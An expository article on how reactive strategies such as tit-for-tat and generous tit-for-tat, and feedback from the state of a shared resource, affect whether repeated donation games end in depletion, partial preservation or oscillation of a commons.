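# When reactive strategies in repeated games avert the tragedy of the commons, and when they fail

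## The shared resource, the repeated game and the reactive strategy

The tragedy of the commons occurs when users ruin a shared resource, though all of them would have been better off had everyone held back. Overgrazed pastures and overfished waters are the usual examples. Game theorists model this as a game in which each user either cooperates, by taking a restrained share, or defects, by taking more than the resource can bear. When the same users meet repeatedly, they can base their next move on what happened before. A reactive strategy is one of the simplest rules for doing this. The player considers only the partner's last move, and cooperates with one probability if the partner cooperated and another if the partner defected. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move. Evolutionary game theorists study which of these rules spread through a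 population and, in recent work, what then happens to the resource.

### Two herds on one pasture

Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each must decide whether to add a cow beyond what the grass can carry. The extra cow earns its owner 3 but does 4 worth of damage to the grass, which the two herders bear equally. Adding the cow therefore leaves the owner 1 better off and the neighbour 2 worse off, so a herder who holds back gives up 1 and spares the neighbour a loss of 2. Game theorists call this a donation game, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, where b > c > 0. Here b = 2 and c = 1.

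Each herder can receive one of four payoffs, conventionally labeled R, P, T and S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls R the "reward" for mutual cooperation, P the "punishment" for mutual defection, T the "temptation" payoff for a sole defector and S the "sucker" payoff for a sole cooperator. The table shows the payoff to the herder who chooses the row, relative to what each herder gets when both overuse the pasture.

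| | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder restrains** | R = b − c = 1 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Herder overuses** | T = b = 2 | P = 0 |

If the neighbour restrains, the herder gets 2 by overusing and 1 by restraining. If the neighbour overuses, the herder gets 0 by overusing and −1 by restraining. Overuse is better by c in both cases, so the herder does not need to predict the neighbour's move or know the neighbour's payoffs. Overuse, or defection, is therefore the dominant move. Both herders choose it and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had restrained.

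Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) points out that R + P also equals T + S in the donation game. Over many rounds, a player's earnings therefore depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on the order of their moves. Players who take turns exploiting each other earn the average of T and S, which is 0.5 per round, while steady cooperation pays 1.

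In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin makes the argument using a pasture open to many herdsmen. Each herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all of the gain, which Hardin sets at +1, and bears only a fraction of the damage, which he sets at −1. Each therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concludes that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He proposes private property for things people can fence, and coercion "mutually agreed upon" for things they cannot, such as air and water. Taken literally, his figures leave the herdsmen as a group no worse off, because the damage from one more animal equals the gain. Ruin follows only if the damage exceeds the gain, as 4 exceeds 3 in the example above.

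Not every commons has these payoffs. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* covers a resource that stays usable as long as enough people hold back. A user whose restraint would decide whether the resource stays usable does better by holding back, so defection no longer dominates. If there are two users and the resource survives only if both hold back, each does best to hold back when the other does, and the remaining problem is trust. The donation game has no such threshold. It is the harder case, because a herder who expects the neighbour to hold back still gains by overusing the grass.

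### Meeting the same partner again

Hardin's herdsman decides whether to add each animal as though nobody would respond. But two neighbours who share a pasture for years both know that if one overuses it this season, the other can do the same next season. Against a neighbour who plays tit-for-tat and begins with restraint, a herder who always overuses the pasture earns 2 in the first season and nothing afterwards. A herder who always restrains earns 1 every season, and has earned more in total by the third.

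It matters a great deal whether the players know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round, because nobody can answer a defection there. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the Rand Corporation researchers usually credited with discovering the dilemma, had two colleagues play it one hundred times in early 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash, in written comments on a draft of their report, doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length, in which each round has some fixed chance of being the last. If that chance is one in ten, for example, a game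 lasts ten rounds on average, but the players never know in advance which round will be the last, so they can't reason backwards from it. Most of the theory of reciprocity concerns games of indefinite length, or their idealised version, a game that never ends.

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) brought the idea into biology. They combined a model of pairs who may meet again with the results of a computer tournament, and concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started among non-cooperators, do well alongside many other strategies and resist invasion once established. Later models put limits on the conclusion about resisting invasion.

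### Reactive strategies on the unit square

A player with the reactive strategy (p, q) cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if the partner defected. A herder with the strategy (0.9, 0.3) shows restraint nine times out of ten after the partner showed restraint, and three times out of ten after the partner overused the pasture.

Since p and q each run from 0 to 1, every reactive strategy is a point in a square. LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, draw it with p along the bottom and q up the side. Always defect (ALLD) is the bottom left corner, (0, 0), and always cooperate (ALLC) is the top right, (1, 1). Tit-for-tat (TFT) is the bottom right, (1, 0). The top left corner, (0, 1), is the strategy of cooperating after defection and defecting after cooperation, which does poorly in evolutionary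 simulations. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) is on the right-hand edge between TFT and ALLC. A player using it always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q, which increases up the edge.

Players on the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC ignore what the partner did, because p and q are equal there. Distance from that diagonal corresponds to the responsiveness r = p − q, the amount by which a partner's cooperation raises the player's own chance of cooperating next time. It is 0 for ALLC and ALLD and 1 for TFT. The herder with (0.9, 0.3) has r = 0.6. A second set of lines fans out from the TFT corner, and strategies on the same line cooperate equally often when they meet a copy of themselves. They cooperate rarely on lines near the bottom edge and often on lines near the right-hand edge.

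A full description also needs an opening move, since there is no last move to react to in the first round. In the long run the opening move makes no difference, except at extreme points such as TFT itself. Two TFT players who open with cooperation cooperate for ever, and two who open with defection never start. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ignore the opening move and treat the game as endless, on the grounds that cooperation rates and payoffs reach 95% of their long-run values in fewer than ten rounds. That holds for moderately responsive players but not for those close to TFT. When both partners have r = 0.9, the gap between their current and long-run cooperation rates shrinks by only a tenth each round, and takes 29 rounds to fall to a twentieth of its original size. The opening moves therefore matter in short relationships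 between highly responsive partners, and if each round is a fishing season or a grazing year, their effect can last for years.

Many strategies are not reactive. A memory-one strategy also depends on the player's own last move, so it requires four probabilities instead of two. A well-known example is win-stay, lose-shift, under which a player cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects after a round in which they differed. No point on the square represents this strategy, or one in which a player waits for two defections in a row before retaliating.

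### The state of the resource

In the game so far, the pasture stays the same from one season to the next. But overuse thins the grass for both herds, which changes what each herder can gain by restraint or overuse. Hardin made a similar point about bison. A hundred and fifty years before he wrote, a plainsman could kill one, take only the tongue and discard the rest without any waste that mattered. With only a few thousand bison left, the same act would be appalling.

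Theorists represent the condition of a commons, such as the fish in a fishery, the standing timber in a forest or the water in an irrigation system, by a single number. This resource state, n, runs from 0 for a depleted resource to 1 for a full one. In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) give the game one set of payoffs at n = 0 and another at n = 1, marked with the subscripts 0 and 1, and blend the two in proportion to n. If restraint always costs 1 and gives the partner 2 on a bare pasture and 3 on a full one, the reward for mutual restraint is 1 at n = 0, 1.25 at n = 0.25 and 2 at n = 1. Defection, meaning overuse, remains the dominant move throughout because the cost of restraint never changes. In other versions, the payoffs at the two ends differ so much that restraint is the better move on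 a bare pasture and overuse is the better move on a full one.

Users' behavior also changes the resource, which recovers when cooperation is common enough and declines when it is not. The change slows near either end of n's range, so n never leaves it. This makes n an index of the resource's condition rather than a count of fish or cattle. It also assumes, optimistically, that a nearly exhausted resource can always recover once enough users cooperate.

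The resource can settle at full depletion (n = 0), partial depletion (0 < n < 1) or full preservation (n = 1). It may also swing indefinitely between better and worse conditions.

Papers use "averted" in conflicting senses. Weitz and colleagues say players have averted the tragedy when the resource settles at an intermediate level. Mandal and colleagues call the same outcome a "component" tragedy and reserve "complete aversion" for a full resource.

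| Ending | Resource state | Weitz and colleagues | Mandal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depletion | n = 0 | tragedy | complete tragedy |
| Partial depletion | n between 0 and 1 | tragedy averted | component tragedy |
| Full preservation | n = 1 | does not occur in their model | complete aversion |

So the 2016 paper's finding that players who meet only once can avert the tragedy agrees with the 2026 paper's finding that such players cannot avert it completely. In both, the resource can stabilise at a partial level but cannot stay full. Mandal and colleagues also write of averting "complete" tragedy, which is easily confused with averting tragedy completely. They mean only that the resource escapes full depletion, so a half-depleted resource would qualify.

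### Two models of selection

The last part of the model is a rule for how strategies spread. The 2024 paper *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes the two time scales that models of reciprocity usually involve. Over the short one, players with fixed strategies meet and collect payoffs. Their strategies change over the long one in response to those payoffs, through imitation or, in biological populations, inheritance. Theorists who study the commons mostly describe this slower change in one of two ways.

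Replicator dynamics tracks the shares of the strategies already present in a population, and no new ones arise. Strategies that do better than average become more common, which Gokhale and Hauert (2016) call the essence of the approach, and strategies that do worse become rarer. Suppose half the herders always restrain, half always overuse, and they meet at random with b = 2 and c = 1. The restrained herders earn 0 on average and the others earn 1, so the restrained share falls. Changing the mixture changes both averages but leaves the gap between them at 1, so restraint eventually disappears.

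Adaptive dynamics starts from a population in which everyone plays the same strategy, a single point on the unit square. A rare mutant appears with a very slightly different p and q. If the mutant earns more against the residents than the residents earn against one another, it takes over, and the population moves a small step to the new point. A long series of such mutants moves the population along a path across the square. Nowak and Sigmund (1990), in *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied reactive strategies in this way, and Mandal and colleagues let the resource change along with the strategy.

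The path assumes that mutants are rare enough for one contest to finish before the next begins, and that their strategies are close to the residents'. The second assumption matters more for a population near ALLD, which cannot escape under adaptive dynamics because every small step towards more cooperation lowers a mutant's payoff. LaPorte and Nowak describe simulations that draw new strategies from anywhere on the square, where a population can leave the neighbourhood of ALLD and reach high levels of cooperation.

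## One-shot players and a resource that answers back

Herders who never meet the same partner twice can't reward restraint or retaliate against overuse. Their pasture survives only if thinning grass changes the payoffs for restraint and overuse. Weitz and colleagues built their 2016 model around that feedback. Its players meet at random and play once, so the model provides a baseline for what happens to a resource without reciprocity.

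### Two equations and four incentives

The model tracks the share of cooperators, x, and the resource state, n:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

The first line is replicator dynamics for two strategies. The second describes the resource, which cooperators restore and defectors degrade. The parameter θ is the rate at which cooperators restore it divided by the rate at which defectors degrade it. The resource grows when x is above 1/(1 + θ). If θ = 2, for example, one cooperator makes up for two defectors, so the resource grows whenever more than a third of the players cooperate. The equations omit a factor that sets how fast the resource changes relative to the strategies.

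Because the payoffs at any n are a blend of those at n = 0 and n = 1, only four differences between payoffs affect the outcome. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) describe these differences as incentives to lead or follow either a "gold rush" on a rich resource or an "environmental movement" on a poor one.

| | When others cooperate | When others defect |
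|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting on a full resource | T1 − R1 (leading a rush) | P1 − S1 (following a rush) |
| Gain from cooperating on a depleted resource | R0 − T0 (following a movement) | S0 − P0 (leading a movement) |

### When defection always pays

If restraint lowers a herder's payoff by 1 at every n, cooperators die out just as they do on an unchanging pasture. Making restraint more valuable to the partner doesn't help, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator and collect the benefit.

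The pasture may improve for a while before it collapses, so a commons in good and improving condition may still be headed for ruin. Suppose θ = 2, both equations run at the same speed, and nine in ten herders initially hold back on a half-depleted pasture. The pasture recovers to about 94% of its full state, then declines to full depletion once the share of restrained herders drops below a third.

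### The four phases of the oscillating tragedy

The outcome is different if each player does better by defecting when the resource is full and by cooperating when it is depleted, whatever the other players do. All four differences in the table are then positive. Weitz and colleagues give the example of bacteria that produce a shared nutrient that takes energy to make. Producers may have the advantage when the nutrient is scarce, and free riders when it is plentiful.

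When the resource is depleted and few players cooperate, cooperation has the higher payoff, so cooperators spread until nearly everyone cooperates. They restore the resource. Once it is nearly full, defection has the higher payoff, and defectors take over while the resource is still in good condition. They then run it down, which gives cooperation the higher payoff again. Weitz and colleagues call this cycle an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

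The swings can grow, fade or repeat unchanged. They grow when

(P1 − S1)/(T1 − R1) > (S0 − P0)/(R0 − T0),

which is the same as saying that the two incentives to follow, multiplied together, exceed the two incentives to lead, multiplied together. The paper's own examples cover all three possibilities. The payoffs below are in the order R, S, T, P, and θ = 2.

| | Repeating swings | Growing swings | Fading swings |
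|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resource | 5, 1, 3, 0 | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.75 | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.05 |
| Full resource | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 4, 1, 4.5, 1.25 | 4, 1, 7, 2 |
| (P1 − S1)/(T1 − R1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (S0 − P0)/(R0 − T0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Outcome | closed orbits around x = 0.33, n = 0.5 | ever wider swings | settles at x = 0.33, n = 0.40 |

In the example with growing swings, a player among cooperators does better to cooperate until n rises to 0.75, and a player among defectors does better to defect until n falls to 0.5. Between those levels the more common strategy has the advantage, so each strategy persists longer than the state of the resource warrants and the swing overshoots. In the example with fading swings, cooperators among cooperators lose their advantage when n rises to 0.33, and defectors among defectors lose theirs when n falls to 0.49. Between those levels the rarer strategy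 does better, which pulls the population back towards a mixture.

As the swings grow, the path gets closer to the four extreme states, in which the players are all cooperators or all defectors and the resource is full or empty. Each state is a resting point that draws the path in from one direction and pushes it out in another. When the resource is nearly empty and cooperators are rare, for instance, the stock keeps shrinking while the cooperators multiply at the rate S0 − P0. The rarer they were at the start, the longer they take to become common, and the emptier the resource is by then. A loop that runs from one unstable resting point to the next is called a heteroclinic cycle. The path approaches this cycle without reaching it, and spends longer near each resting point on every lap.

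The rates at the four resting points also show where the condition comes from. Multiply the four rates at which the path closes in, and divide by the four rates at which it leaves. Both θ and the speed of the resource cancel, and what remains is

(P1 − S1)(R0 − T0) / [(T1 − R1)(S0 − P0)].

In the example with growing swings this is 3, so each lap lasts about three times as long as the one before. If the cooperators' share falls to one in a hundred on one lap, it falls to roughly one in a million on the next.

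In the example with repeating swings the figure is exactly 1. Its two sets of payoffs mirror each other, since a cooperator on the depleted resource earns what a defector earns on the full one. The population stays on whichever orbit it starts on. When strategies change ten times as fast as the resource, a population that starts at x = 0.4 and n = 0.45 keeps the resource between about 0.445 and 0.555, while one that starts at x = 0.9 and n = 0.01 swings it from below 0.01 to above 0.99. A shock moves the population to another orbit, where it stays. The same property holds for any donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff when the resource is full and raises it when the resource is depleted, because the size of that change does not depend on what the partner does.

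### What has to pay on a depleted resource

Weitz and colleagues then kept defection dominant on the full resource and varied the payoffs on the depleted one.

| On a depleted resource, cooperating pays | Outcome |
|---|---|
| never (S0 < P0, R0 < T0) | full depletion |
| only among cooperators (S0 < P0, R0 > T0) | full depletion |
| only among defectors (S0 > P0, R0 < T0) | full or partial depletion |
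| always (S0 > P0, R0 > T0) | partial depletion or endless swings |

In the second row, the population ends up as all defectors on a depleted resource from any starting point. Cooperators who are already common on a depleted resource will restore it, but defectors then take over and run it down again, after which a lone cooperator can do no better than the defectors around it. The resource therefore escapes full depletion only if, when it is depleted, cooperating against defectors yields a higher payoff than defecting against them (S0 > P0).

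That condition isn't sufficient. In one of the paper's simulations, θ is 0.2, so the resource grows only if more than 83% of players cooperate. When the resource is depleted, cooperation settles at 75%, so the resource stays empty. Raising S0 from 4 to 9 moves that balance to 89%. The resource then begins to recover, which makes defection more attractive, and the system settles at 83% cooperators with n at about 0.21.

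Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, treat the payoffs on the depleted resource as a policy, such as a subsidy for electric vehicles. In their restatement of the 2016 result, the incentive to follow, R0 − T0, must be below (S0 − P0)(T1 − R1)/(P1 − S1). In the example with growing swings, the limit is 0.5 and the actual value is 1.5. Lowering the value to 0.4 would stop the swings, and the resource would settle at about 0.47. In this model, a subsidy for restraint on a depleted commons works best if it goes to people who hold back while others don't. Paying too much to people who join a majority already holding back makes the swings return.

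They also add other populations that share the resource and never have a reason to hold back. The one responsible population can compensate up to a point. In the example with fading swings, where n settles at 0.40, n falls only to 0.33 as the outsiders' extraction rises towards the responsible population's maximum rate of restoration. Beyond that rate n falls to zero, so the level of the resource gives little warning of the collapse.

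The 2016 classification, including its requirement that S0 exceed P0, holds if defection is dominant when the resource is full. *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback* (Ito and Yamamichi, 2024) drops that assumption and covers every pairing of four types of game. It identifies nine kinds of bistability, in which the starting point decides between two outcomes. In one example, a lone cooperator does worse than defectors on the depleted resource (S0 = 1, P0 = 4), but on the full resource the two coexist with 75% cooperating, which is more than enough to maintain the resource when θ = 2. Some starting points lead to full preservation and others to full depletion. Ito and Yamamichi see a resemblance to laboratory yeast, in which a strain that makes a sugar-digesting enzyme either coexists with a free-riding strain or dies out with it. They did not estimate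 payoffs from the yeast, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Resources that recover or decay by themselves

The resource in the 2016 model has no growth of its own. If θ = 2 and half the players cooperate, it climbs until it is full, whereas a real fish stock would settle where growth balances the catch. Tilman and colleagues replaced the resource equation with one for a stock that regrows up to a natural ceiling while users take more or less from it depending on their effort. They set n = 1 at the level where the stock settles if everyone fishes lightly, and n = 0 at the level where it settles if everyone fishes heavily. Some fish therefore remain at n = 0, which in the 2016 model means full depletion. They treated pollution that decays by itself in the same way. In both the fishing and pollution models, n moves towards x and stops there.

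This pull damps the swings. Lasting swings now require a slow resource as well as incentives to follow that outweigh the incentives to lead. Consider a pollutant with T1 − R1 = 2, P1 − S1 = 1, S0 − P0 = 1 and R0 − T0 = 3. The incentives to follow multiply to 3 and those to lead to 2, which in the 2016 model would produce a heteroclinic cycle at any speed. By the formula in the *Supplementary Information for "Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks"*, the swings persist here only if the pollutant's speed relative to strategy change is below about 0.065. Above that, x and n settle at 0.58. Below it, simulations show a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach, so the swings keep a constant size. (Reactive strategies can produce limit cycles too, as a later section explains.)

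Tilman and colleagues also explain why speed makes no difference in the 2016 model. They picture a resource made of many parts, such as individual fish, each of which changes state when the share of cooperators crosses a threshold. The 2016 equation describes the special case in which all the thresholds are the same. If they differ at all, speed matters.

Their model of an ordinary fishery doesn't cycle. Each boat's profit is the value of its catch minus the cost of its effort, so other boats affect it only through the stock. Leading and following are therefore equally profitable, and the fleet settles into a stable mix of light and heavy fishing. A price that falls as the total catch rises doesn't produce cycles either, because it affects all boats alike. Cycles appear if boats become more efficient at a way of fishing as more of them adopt it, since that gives them an extra reason to follow.

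Regrowth also weakens the requirement that S0 exceed P0. Even when nobody gains by being the first to hold back, a population that starts with enough cooperators can sometimes sustain a partial stock if mutual cooperation has a high payoff when the resource is poor and the resource responds quickly enough. The stock then stops rising at a middling level where cooperation is still worthwhile, below the level at which defectors take over. From other starting points, the population still ends up using the resource heavily.

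*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) models the limiting case of a fast resource by setting the resource level n equal to the fraction of cooperators x at every moment. This leaves only one variable, which can't cycle, so the population always comes to rest. With the mirrored payoffs that produce endless orbits in the 2016 model, it settles at half cooperators. The orbits therefore depend on the resource lagging behind the behaviour that changes it.

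### Small numbers and random shocks

A finite population can't complete a heteroclinic cycle, because the last cooperator disappears long before the cooperators' share reaches one in a million. Yet Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial Interactions and Oscillatory Tragedies of the Commons*, found rules for switching strategies under which the oscillating tragedy also appears in random simulations of individual players. *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (2025) extends the mirrored payoffs to networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours. In these networks, the number of neighbours affects how large the swings can get.

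Random shocks to the resource can calm the swings. Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, let the amount that users can reach vary around n, as when heat or humidity makes the same stock easier or harder to harvest. Good and bad shocks don't cancel out, because a strategy's chance of reproducing isn't a linear function of its payoff, and the net effect favours the rarer strategy. With mirrored payoffs and θ = 1, any amount of noise turns the closed orbits into a steady mix. In simulations of 40,000 players, which reintroduced a single mutant whenever one strategy died out, the swings shrank as the noise increased. Calming a heteroclinic cycle takes much more noise. In the paper's example with θ = 1, the standard deviation must be about 0.68 on a scale where 0 is an empty resource and 1 is a full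 one. With shocks that large, the amount within reach would fall below 0 or above 1 almost half the time.

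## How answering the last move makes cooperation pay

Herders who meet only once can benefit from restraint only because of the state of the pasture. Herders who face the same neighbour every season have another reason to hold back, even if the pasture never changes. To see how strong that reason is, suppose for now that the state of the resource is fixed, so b and c are constant.

### How often two players cooperate

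Suppose one herder uses the strategy (p, q) and in the long run holds back in a share x of all seasons. The neighbour uses (p′, q′) and holds back in a share y. The first herder holds back with probability q after the neighbour has overused the pasture, and with a probability higher by r = p − q after the neighbour has held back. The same goes for the neighbour, which gives two equations:

x = q + ry

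y = q′ + r′x

Solving them together gives the long-run cooperation rates:

x = (q + rq′)/(1 − rr′)

y = (q′ + r′q)/(1 − rr′)

If both herders use (p, q), the two rates are equal and the formula shrinks to

C = q/(1 − r).

The denominator, 1 − r, equals (1 − p) + q. The cooperation rate therefore depends on how q, the chance of returning to cooperation after the partner defects, compares with 1 − p, the chance of abandoning it after the partner cooperates. For a herder with (0.9, 0.3), these chances are 0.3 and 0.1, so two such herders cooperate three quarters of the time. Strategies with the same ratio of q to 1 − p have the same cooperation rate and lie on a straight line through the TFT corner of the square.

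The formula breaks down only if both players respond deterministically. Sigmund's *The Calculus of Selfishness* (2010) gives the example of two TFT players, one of whom opens with cooperation and the other with defection. Each copies the other's last move, so both alternate between cooperating and defecting forever.

Suppose a herder who uses (0.9, 0.3) shares a pasture with one who uses (0.5, 0.4). By the formula, the first holds back 57% of the time and the second 46%. The table below shows the payoff per season to the herder in each row when b = 2 and c = 1.

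| | Neighbour uses (0.9, 0.3) | Neighbour uses (0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder uses (0.9, 0.3)** | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| **Herder uses (0.5, 0.4)** | 0.69 | 0.44 |

In the mixed pair, the herder who holds back more earns 0.34 and the other earns 0.69. The more cooperative player earns less in every mixed pair because it gives up more and receives less. Sigmund also shows that if one reactive strategy cooperates more with its own copy than another does with its own, it also cooperates more when the two meet, and so never earns more than its partner.

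Selection, however, depends on how players do against the same neighbours, so the numbers to compare are those within a column. A herder whose neighbour uses (0.9, 0.3) earns 0.75 by also using (0.9, 0.3) and 0.69 by using (0.5, 0.4). If the neighbour uses (0.5, 0.4), the herder does better with (0.5, 0.4) than with (0.9, 0.3).

### Why r must exceed c/b

A herder's payoff per season is by − cx, the benefit of the neighbour's restraint minus the cost of the herder's own. Since y = q′ + r′x, the payoff is also

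bq′ + (br′ − c)x.

The herder can change only x in this expression. Each additional act of restraint lowers the herder's payoff by c and raises the neighbour's chance of holding back next season by r′, which is worth br′ to the herder. Restraint therefore benefits the herder if br′ is greater than c, that is, if the neighbour's responsiveness r′ is greater than c/b.

The neighbour's response may make the herder more likely to hold back the season after, and so on. But each time the herder holds back again, it also costs c and brings back br′, so these later acts make the gain or loss larger without changing its sign.

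With b = 2 and c = 1, holding back pays only if the neighbour's responsiveness exceeds 0.5. A neighbour with (0.9, 0.3) has a responsiveness of 0.6 and returns 1.2 for every 1 that a herder gives up. A neighbour with (0.5, 0.4) returns only 0.2. An ALLC neighbour holds back whatever the herder does, so it returns nothing and gives the herder no reason to hold back. A neighbour's responsiveness therefore matters more to a herder's choice than how often the neighbour holds back.

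A player can't get around this condition by remembering more moves. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) show in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that, against a reactive player, any finite-memory strategy earns exactly what a player would earn by cooperating at random with the same overall frequency. An opponent therefore gains nothing by arranging its cooperation and defection in a particular pattern.

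### Circular arcs around tit-for-tat

In a population where everyone uses the same (p, q), any mutant who cooperates more than the residents earns more than they do if the residents' responsiveness r is above c/b. If r is below c/b, any mutant who cooperates less earns more. Sigmund calls the part of the square where r exceeds c/b the cooperation-rewarding zone. It is a triangle in the corner around TFT.

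Adaptive dynamics also requires the direction in which p and q change. A slightly higher p makes a difference only after the partner has cooperated, which happens in a share q/(1 − r) of rounds. A slightly higher q makes a difference only after the partner has defected, which happens in the remaining share, (1 − p)/(1 − r). The two changes therefore affect the payoff in the proportion q to 1 − p, and the equations are

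dp/dt = qK

dq/dt = (1 − p)K

K = (br − c)/[(1 − r)(1 − r²)].

The denominator of K is positive everywhere except at a few extreme points such as TFT, so K has the same sign as br − c. Inside the cooperation-rewarding zone, where br > c, p and q both rise. Outside it both fall, so selection never favours more reciprocity together with less forgiveness.

The equations also keep (1 − p)² + q² constant, because its rate of change is −2(1 − p)qK + 2q(1 − p)K = 0. This quantity is the squared distance from the TFT corner, so a population moves along a circular arc around TFT and never gets closer to it. Sigmund describes TFT as "a pivot, rather than a target, of adaptation".

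Nowak and Sigmund's 1990 paper covers two-player, two-move repeated games in general. Sigmund's book gives the equations for the donation game and notes that the motion is at right angles to the line to TFT, which makes the arcs circular. Mandal and colleagues obtain the same factors, q and 1 − p, for any payoffs R, S, T and P. Payoffs other than the donation game's change the shape of the cooperation-rewarding zone, but the motion still follows circular arcs.

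The table follows three populations with b = 2 and c = 1.

| Start | r | Distance from TFT | End | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.22 | (1, 0.22) | rises from 67% to 100% |
| (0.6, 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.47 | (0.53, 0.03) | falls from 38% to 6% |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.64 | (0.36, 0) | falls from 44% to 0 |

The population that starts at (0.9, 0.2) is inside the zone, so it climbs until p reaches 1. The one that starts at (0.5, 0.4) slides down until q reaches 0. The one that starts at (0.6, 0.25) also slides, but q falls faster than p, so its responsiveness r increases. When r reaches 0.5, K is zero and the population stops changing.

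A population's initial cooperation rate is a poor predictor of its final rate. The population at (0.5, 0.4) initially cooperates more than the one at (0.6, 0.25), yet it ends with no cooperation. A population at (0.9, 0.02) initially cooperates only 17% of the time, but it is highly responsive and rises to full cooperation.

The distance from TFT is much more informative. With these payoffs, a population less than 0.35 from TFT always reaches full cooperation, because its whole arc lies inside the zone. A population more than 0.5 away always loses cooperation entirely, because its whole arc lies outside the zone. Between those distances, the arc crosses the edge of the zone twice. Populations above the upper crossing rise to full cooperation, and the rest settle at the lower crossing, where they cooperate less than half the time.

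About 11% of the square's area leads to full cooperation, 8% to partial cooperation and 80% to none. Even if the benefit is five times the cost, only 29% leads to full cooperation. Small steps alone therefore don't reliably lead to cooperation unless the population is already fairly responsive.

These results assume that mutations change p and q equally often and by similar amounts. If they don't, the arcs become elliptical and the end points shift. The population at (0.9, 0.2) would end with q at about 0.28 if mutations in q were four times as common as mutations in p, and at about 0.21 if mutations in p were four times as common. Cooperation would still rise wherever r > c/b and fall wherever r < c/b.

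Lesigang and colleagues characterise every reactive strategy that is a best response to itself, so that no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, however different. In the donation game these strategies form three groups. Fully cooperative players use (1, q) with q no greater than 1 − c/b, fully defecting players use (p, 0) with p no greater than c/b, and the rest lie on the line r = c/b. Every arc ends in one of these groups, but not every equilibrium on the line is an end point. Populations settle on the line only where they cooperate less than half the time. Above that level, a small disturbance can send them up to full cooperation or down to the lower crossing.

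Populations on the line are the least secure. A player there gives every partner the payoff bq whatever the partner does, so newcomers do as well as residents and can replace them by chance. Lesigang and colleagues simulated random newcomers in a donation game with an added, moderately cooperative move, and found that newcomers displaced strategies of this type more often than any other type of equilibrium strategy. A population that settles at 6% cooperation therefore stays there only temporarily.

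### Mistakes and forgiveness

TFT is the most responsive strategy, but two players who use it cooperate badly when they make mistakes. Suppose one herder's cow strays onto the shared pasture by accident. The neighbour overuses the pasture in return next season, the first herder retaliates the season after, and the two keep alternating. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this alternation as TFT's weakness in a noisy environment and credits Axelrod with the observation. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may lead both herders to overuse the pasture every season until one of them makes a further mistake.

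If TFT players make the wrong move 1% of the time, their strategy is effectively (0.99, 0.01), and its cooperation rate is 0.01/0.02, or one half. The rate is the same for any other frequency of mistakes, as long as mistakes in both directions are equally common. Rarer mistakes only postpone the decline. With 1% mistakes, the cooperation rate of two players who begin by cooperating takes about 34 rounds to fall to 75%, halfway to its long-run level.

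Accidental defection and accidental cooperation may not be equally common. Sigmund considers players who sometimes lack the means to give help they intended, but who rarely help by accident. If accidental cooperation is k times as frequent as accidental defection, two TFT players cooperate at a rate of k/(1 + k). With k = 0.1 the rate is about 9%, and with k = 0 cooperation disappears, because nothing ends the mutual retaliation. Herders are probably more likely to overuse a pasture by accident than to spare it by accident, so the rate of one half that holds when k = 1 is optimistic for a commons.

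Forgiveness repairs most of the damage from mistakes. When two players both use (0.99, 0.2), each defection provokes another with probability 0.8, so a mistake leads to five defections on average, counting the mistake itself. With one mistake per hundred moves, they cooperate about 95% of the time. Under TFT, retaliation for a single mistake continues until the next mistake.

Too much forgiveness lets defectors in. Against a partner with (1, q), a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating saves c. The partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the player b. Defecting is therefore unprofitable only if b(1 − q) is greater than c, which means

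q < 1 − c/b.

Comparing cooperation with constant defection (ALLD) gives the same limit on forgiveness. Against a partner playing (1, q), who forgives a defection with probability q, an ALLD player earns an average of bq per round, while cooperators earn b − c from each other. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player can therefore forgive up to half of all defections before ALLD earns more than cooperation. If q is 0.6, an ALLD player earns 1.2 per round, while cooperators earn 1 from each other.

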